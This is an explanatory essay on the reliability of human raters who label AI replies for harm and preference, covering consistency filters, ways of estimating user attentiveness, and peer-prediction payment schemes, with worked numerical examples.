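One rater gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0. That gap is hard to defend, but the requests may not be fully equivalent. The first was for a rapid increase in reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the second was for maximum power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns. Some raters may have read the second as an engineering question. Its average score was 15 points lower, which suggests that many raters saw it as less harmful, so part of the inconsistency could come from a reading that other raters shared.

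The app requests raise a similar problem. One includes the phrase "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps. Elsewhere, Ghafouri and colleagues treat stated safe intentions as a reason to expect a lower harm score. However, the two requests have almost the same average score, so any effect of the phrase must have differed between raters. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that independent checks would help.

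The Goldman Sachs pair shows how the bottom of the scale limits the difference between a rater's two scores. Raters who think a question is harmless will score it near zero both times. The low rate of large differences therefore doesn't mean that raters had firmer opinions about executives' degrees than about reactors.

As with identical repeats, a rater can pass this consistency check by following a fixed habit, such as scoring every request 50 without reading it. Adding pairs of clearly different requests would help, since a careful rater should score those differently. But the requester would then need to know which request in each pair deserves the higher score, which amounts to a small answer key.

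The four non-equivalent pairs had such a key. In 7.9% of cases, raters scored the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher. One rater gave 100 to a request for a scene of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues say no coherent set of values could explain this, though they allow that the rater may have confused the scale. Other reversals are easier to defend. The researchers expected a question about self-injury to seem safer when the user claimed to want to avoid the risks, but a suspicious rater might see that claim as a pretext.

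### How steady are people's answers?

Planned repeats give a better idea of how consistent careful raters will be. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared chatbot replies again after three days and preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had originally called one reply only slightly better, they repeated their choice 58.6% of the time. A rater who picks a favored reply 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would also repeat a choice 68% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a lean can be a weak but real preference.

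The researchers responded by testing their models only on comparisons where participants had called one reply much better. This made the test set more reliable but excluded the closer judgments.

People are inconsistent on ordinary surveys too. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compared the answers 200 people gave in two sessions, two weeks apart. Participants gave the same answer to 80% of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and to 58% of the items on a personality test. However, their overall trait scores, which combine the personality items, had a correlation of 0.88 between the two sessions. Someone can therefore have a stable trait and still change many of the individual answers used to measure it.

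The same seems to be true of preferences about AI. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years. When shown their earlier descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences. Participants then talked to four models at once, rated each conversation and ranked the models. The top-rated model was also the top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time, although each person gave both judgments in the same trial.

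A changed answer can also be an improvement. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label techniques of social influence before and after a larger annotation job. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.442 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with about 0.32 between annotators. The paper points out that perfect agreement with earlier labels would have ruled out any gain in competence. A strict consistency filter would penalize raters for learning, especially if the requester gave them feedback between the two attempts.

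So a single changed answer is weak evidence that a rater has no opinion. Repeated changes on clear-cut items are more worrying, because careful raters have little reason to change their answers on them.

### How filtering changed the harm verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half to study how inconsistency affects results. They report that the less consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average, and that removing those raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

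The filter had no answer key, but it could still change the answer because raters' consistency was correlated with their leniency. Suppose 60% of the more consistent half of raters call a request harmful, and 40% of the less consistent half do. A majority of five raters drawn at random from the full group would call the request harmful half the time. If the requester keeps only the more consistent half, that rises to 68%, even though nobody has decided that the stricter raters are right.

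The measure of consistency in this analysis did not use repeated items. Three AI models sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, the researchers calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ expected variance in random groups of that rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 counts as consistent, and a ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across random prompts.

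This is a poor measure of consistency for PluriHarms, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts with different levels of harm. Suppose a theme contains five requests of increasing severity. A strict rater scores them 80, 90, 95, 100 and 100, and a more lenient one scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Both respond sensibly to severity and might give the same scores a week later. If the expected variance is 1,000 for each, the strict rater's ratio is 0.07 and the lenient rater's is 1. The filter would keep the strict rater and could remove the lenient one for distinguishing more sharply between requests.

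Raters with higher inconsistency ratios tended to give lower average harm scores (a correlation of −0.65), which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that unstable raters are more permissive. But much of this link could come from the way strict raters' scores crowd together near the top of the scale in dangerous themes, which lowers their ratios even if their opinions are no more stable. This filter favors raters who give uniform answers within a theme, whereas Google's filter for DICES treated uniform answers as a warning sign.

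The size of the effect is also uncertain. The two halves differ by 13.2 points, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half, rather than from all raters, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure of 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts together.

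Some of those changes may have nothing to do with consistency. Many PluriHarms prompts divide opinion almost evenly, so removing half the raters at random could also reverse some verdicts, though the paper does not report how many.

Demographic, political and psychological traits explained very little of the variation in the ratio. A requester who checked only the demographic balance of the remaining raters would therefore probably not notice that the group had become stricter.

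Giving inconsistent raters less weight is a milder option. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a dataset about how robots should behave around people, repeated the same 20 scenarios for every participant and gave more weight to those who answered more consistently. This keeps everyone in the data, but if people with a particular opinion tend to answer more consistently, the result still shifts towards that opinion.

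### Objections about attention and cost

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persists among raters who pass attention checks and answer consistently on unambiguous items. Their appendices contain no separate test of this, but PluriHarms gives it some support. Li and colleagues inserted three instructed items and excluded the eight of 108 participants who failed any of them. The remaining 100 raters gave three plainly harmful prompts an average rating of 92 and three plainly benign ones an average of 6.6.

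But those averages don't show that every rater handled the plain cases well, and three instructed items are weak evidence of attention across 150 prompts. A score of 0 for a reactor request could be a slip of the mouse. If the researchers had shown the reactor prompts again, they could have checked whether the rater gave the same scores of 100 and 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that small checks are affordable. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that raters don't just remember their answer. Adding reworded items would raise the extra cost to between 15% and 25%.

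Twenty repeats are too few for a strict pass mark on contested pairs. A careful rater who repeats 68% of choices, like the participants in the three-day retest, would fail a 70% pass mark 47% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest basing the limit on how much attentive raters vary on clear-cut items. If the repeated items were contested, careful raters would fail more often under that limit, because they vary more on contested items. A requester could instead repeat clear-cut items to decide whom to remove, and use repeats of contested items only to estimate how firm people's preferences are.

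Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on filtered labels, and they describe the effect of filtering or weighting labels on reward models as an open question. OpenAI's summarization researchers had found that excluding raters with poorer agreement didn't help, but they measured raters' agreement with other people rather than with their own earlier answers.

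## Inferring reliability without an answer key: chatbot users as raters, 2025

Repeated items work only if the requester controls what each rater sees. A company that collects preferences from chatbot users lacks that control because the users write the messages. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows a user two replies to the same message and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users are the best judges of replies to their own questions but have no incentive to choose carefully, and that the company can't insert gold questions or repeats into their conversations. Cai and Li propose estimating each user's attentiveness from their ordinary choices.

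### Pairing a stronger model with a weaker one

Developers often take both replies from the same model. Neither reply is then better on average, so attentive users and random clickers both choose the first one about half the time. Cai and Li instead take one reply from a stronger model and the other from a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's reply more often, while random clickers still choose each half the time.

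The statistical model applies the effort formula from the golden-questions scheme to a user's whole history. If η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and µ is the share of comparisons in which people in general prefer A's reply, the user picks A with probability

P(A) = ½ + η × (µ − ½)

The software only has to count how often each user chose A, without looking at the messages or replies.

The company does need an estimate of µ. Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons. The company uses this small answer key only to set a benchmark, not to mark individual choices. With 50 labels and a µ of about 80%, the margin of error would be roughly 11 percentage points.

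### Estimating attentiveness step by step

At the start, the company doesn't know how many users are attentive. Cai and Li use expectation-maximization, the type of algorithm that Dawid and Skene used for patient records. The simplest version assumes two types of user, casual and attentive:

1. Start with a guess. Suppose half the users are casual (η = 0.2) and half are attentive (η = 0.9). With µ at 80%, these types pick A 56% and 77% of the time.
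2. Calculate each user's probability of being attentive. Under this guess, it is 92% for someone who chose A in 36 of 50 comparisons and 3% for someone who chose A in 30.
3. Update the guess. The new share of attentive users is the average of these probabilities. Each type's new attentiveness level comes from how often its likely members chose A.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

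The company then discards all choices made by users whose estimated attentiveness is too low. Cai and Li prove that the estimates approach the true values as the numbers of users and comparisons grow, if µ is known and the same for everyone. In one simulation, the largest error was 12% with 200 users making 50 comparisons each, and 1.3% with 400 users making 100 each.

### What the experiments found

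Cai and Li's experiments used 400 simulated users and no real ones. Each simulated user made up to 50 comparisons, choosing the reply with the higher score from a reward model when attentive and choosing at random otherwise. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on either all the choices or only those of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often each trained version beat the original model.

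| Source of prompts | Simulated users | Trained on all users | Trained on filtered users |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | One-fifth casual, the rest attentive | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Wide range of attentiveness | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | One-fifth casual, the rest attentive | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Wide range of attentiveness | 67% | 68% |

Cai and Li write that filtering improved average reward scores by more than 10%, but the improvement in the last row of their table was only about 1%.

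Filtering also helped only when the two models differed in quality. It raised the win rate from 58% to 64% when people would prefer A 98% of the time, and from 60% to 64% when they would prefer A 74% of the time. When both replies came from the same model, the rate stayed at 59%. Selecting users by their true attentiveness, which a real company can't observe, gave 67% in all three cases.

The same reward model simulated the users and determined which trained model won. The results therefore show that the filter can remove random noise, but they don't show that real people would prefer the trained model. Fully attentive simulated users always agreed on which of two replies was better, so the experiments contained no contested items.

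### A sincere preference for the weaker model

If all users make the same number of comparisons, ranking them by estimated attentiveness is the same as ranking them by how often they chose A. This is a problem when careful users want different things.

Suppose A writes thorough replies and B writes short ones. Of 100 careful users, 60 prefer thorough replies and pick A 90% of the time, while 40 prefer short ones and pick A 30% of the time. Together they pick A 66% of the time, which is µ. For one of the 40, the formula gives an attentiveness of (0.30 − 0.50) / (0.66 − 0.50), or −1.25, which is raised to zero, the bottom of the scale. Random clickers pick A half the time, so they rank above the 40, and a company that discarded the lowest-ranked users would remove those careful users before any typical random clicker.

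A rater with a milder preference can also be indistinguishable from a random clicker. Someone who values A's accuracy but likes B's brevity might choose each half the time.

Cai and Li recognize that µ may differ between users, but attribute the difference to the subjects users ask about. They show that choices alone can't distinguish low attentiveness from a low µ. A fully attentive user with a µ of 60% picks A as often as a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 and a µ of 100%. They suggest grouping users by subject, estimating each user's µ with a reward model, or starting from a plausible range of values. None of these remedies is designed for two careful users who would choose differently between the same replies, and using a reward model trained on majority preferences could make a careful user with minority preferences look inattentive.

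Grouping users by taste would work in principle. If the company knew that the forty belonged to a group with a µ of 30%, it would count them as fully attentive. But it would have to learn their tastes from the same choices it uses to measure their attention.

A simpler correction would treat a strong lean in either direction as a sign of attention, because a random clicker has only about a 0.3% chance of choosing B at least 35 times in 50. This correction would keep most of the forty, but it would also keep saboteurs and still miss careful users with no overall lean.

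Users whose choices the company discards lose no pay, unlike raters who fail a gold check, but they lose their influence on the model, probably without finding out.

### Peer prediction

Cai and Li suggest that companies could reward attentive users with points or badges. Users who learned how the scoring worked could then earn more by guessing which reply came from the stronger model. Economists have studied how to design rewards so that honest answers earn the most, even when nobody can check them.

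Paying people for agreement doesn't achieve this, as Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) explain in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product satisfies 85% of buyers and a poor one 45%. A dissatisfied buyer can infer that the product is probably poor, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being satisfied. A dissatisfied buyer who was paid for agreeing with the next one would therefore claim to be satisfied.

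Their method, peer prediction, pays for a forecast instead. The requester uses one buyer's report to forecast another's, then pays the first buyer according to the forecast's accuracy. A report of dissatisfaction leads to a forecast that the other buyer has a 54% chance of being satisfied, and a report of satisfaction raises this to 71%. The dissatisfied buyer believes that 54% is correct and so has a reason to be honest. If the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other buyer's actual report, the expected scores are:

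- Honest report: 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69
- False report: 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

The requester can add a fixed amount to every score so that nobody has to pay.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The requester must know the percentages in advance to make these forecasts. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) avoids this by asking each rater for two things, an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer earns more if it is "surprisingly common", meaning that more people gave it than raters predicted. Its score is

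ln(actual share ÷ typical predicted share)

where the typical prediction is the geometric mean of all the raters' predictions. Raters also earn points for accurate predictions.

Suppose 100 raters judge whether a chatbot's fasting advice to a teenager is harmful. Thirty say it is and predict that 35% of raters will say so. The other 70 say it isn't and predict that 15% will call it harmful.

| Answer | Actual share | Typical predicted share | Score for the answer |
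|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30% | 19% | +0.44 |
| Not harmful | 70% | 78% | −0.11 |

The minority answer earns more. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Raters who find the advice harmful expect more people to agree with them than other raters predict, so they expect their honest answer to be surprisingly common.

Minority answers don't always score well. If the typical prediction for "harmful" had been 40%, that answer would have scored −0.29. Raters in a minority whose size everyone overestimates could therefore lose money by answering honestly.

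### Where the guarantees fail

Under both methods, honesty is the best strategy if other raters are honest and everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed. Raters who know that their view is unusual may not share those beliefs. Suppose a requester applies the percentages from the product example to safety ratings, with "safe" in place of "satisfied". A rater recognizes a racist allusion in a reply but expects 75% of others to miss it and answer "safe". The rater's expected score is −0.66 for reporting "unsafe" and −0.57 for reporting "safe". Lying has the higher expected score whenever this rater expects more than about 63% of others to say "safe".

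Miller and colleagues suggest modeling different types of raters or letting raters report their background beliefs. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, call the assumption of shared beliefs the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice. They prove that a large and diverse pool can make honesty nearly optimal without that assumption, but their experiments scored language models' answers, not people's preferences.

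Small samples cause a different problem for the truth serum, whose original proof assumes a very large number of raters. Suppose only three people judge the fasting advice, and the typical predictions are the same as before. If a rater who finds the advice harmless answers "harmful" anyway, that answer's share would be at least a third, so it would score at least 0.54. An honest answer would score 0.11 on average if the rater expects each of the other two to have a 15% chance of saying "harmful". Later versions handle small groups, but raters still have the extra work of making predictions.

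Raters can also earn money without reading anything. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) cites research showing that always giving the same answer can pay more than honesty under peer prediction, and that some uninformative outcome like this is unavoidable. In the product example, if everyone always reports satisfaction, each person scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, while honest buyers average −0.63. Nobody gains by being the only one to answer differently. The paper proposes a scheme without this weakness, but it needs tasks whose answers a supervisor can check.

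To discourage collusion, Miller and colleagues suggest waiting until all the reports are in before choosing whom to compare each rater with. The requester can also fund each rater's payment from the other raters, so that they can't profit as a group. Even then, raters who agreed to give the same answer would avoid the effort of reading.

The standard guarantees also concern average scores, so they assume that every extra point is worth the same to a rater. That isn't true when a bonus depends on reaching a threshold, as in the golden-questions scheme. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) therefore proposes a method for two-choice questions in which honest answers give a rater the best chance of reaching any given score.

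### Tests on preference data

In a study of raters' use of AI, Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested a form of peer prediction on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot replies. Two ordinary raters and two experts had judged each pair. The researchers replaced some of the raters with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4's answers, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer.

Their method adds points when two raters agree on the same item and subtracts points when their answers to two different items match. Someone who always gives the same answer gains and loses points equally, so their score is about zero. To keep raters from gaining by copying a chatbot's answers, the researchers run GPT-4 themselves and compare only items to which it gave the same label.

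With the GPT-4 comparison, a randomly chosen original rater outscored a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time. The figure was 70% without it, 68% for Dawid and Skene's method and 65% for simple agreement. In the worst tenth of trials, the three older methods did worse than guessing.

Some original raters still scored below the cheaters' average. The researchers suggest that these raters may also have cheated or had difficult items, but unusual tastes could also explain it. In the earlier example of sixty raters against forty, one of the forty would agree with a randomly chosen colleague on only 42% of contested items, compared with 50% for a random clicker. If half the items were clear-cut, this careful rater would average about 0.16 points per item, while one of the sixty would average 0.24 and the clicker zero. A requester with a low pass mark could therefore keep careful dissenters on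 a job with both clear-cut and contested items, whereas Dawid and Skene's method would give them no weight.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying people to rank items, with the payment based on how many pairs they put in the same order as a randomly chosen peer. The paper proves that honesty is the best strategy if everyone sees an imperfect version of one underlying order, because each honest comparison is then more likely than not to match the peer's. The forty's 42% agreement breaks this condition, so they would earn more by hiding their views. In tests on simulated rankings and a dataset of people's sushi preferences, payments tracked ranking quality better than under the other methods tried. Neither team paid people according to these scores, so neither tested whether real dissenters would hide their views.
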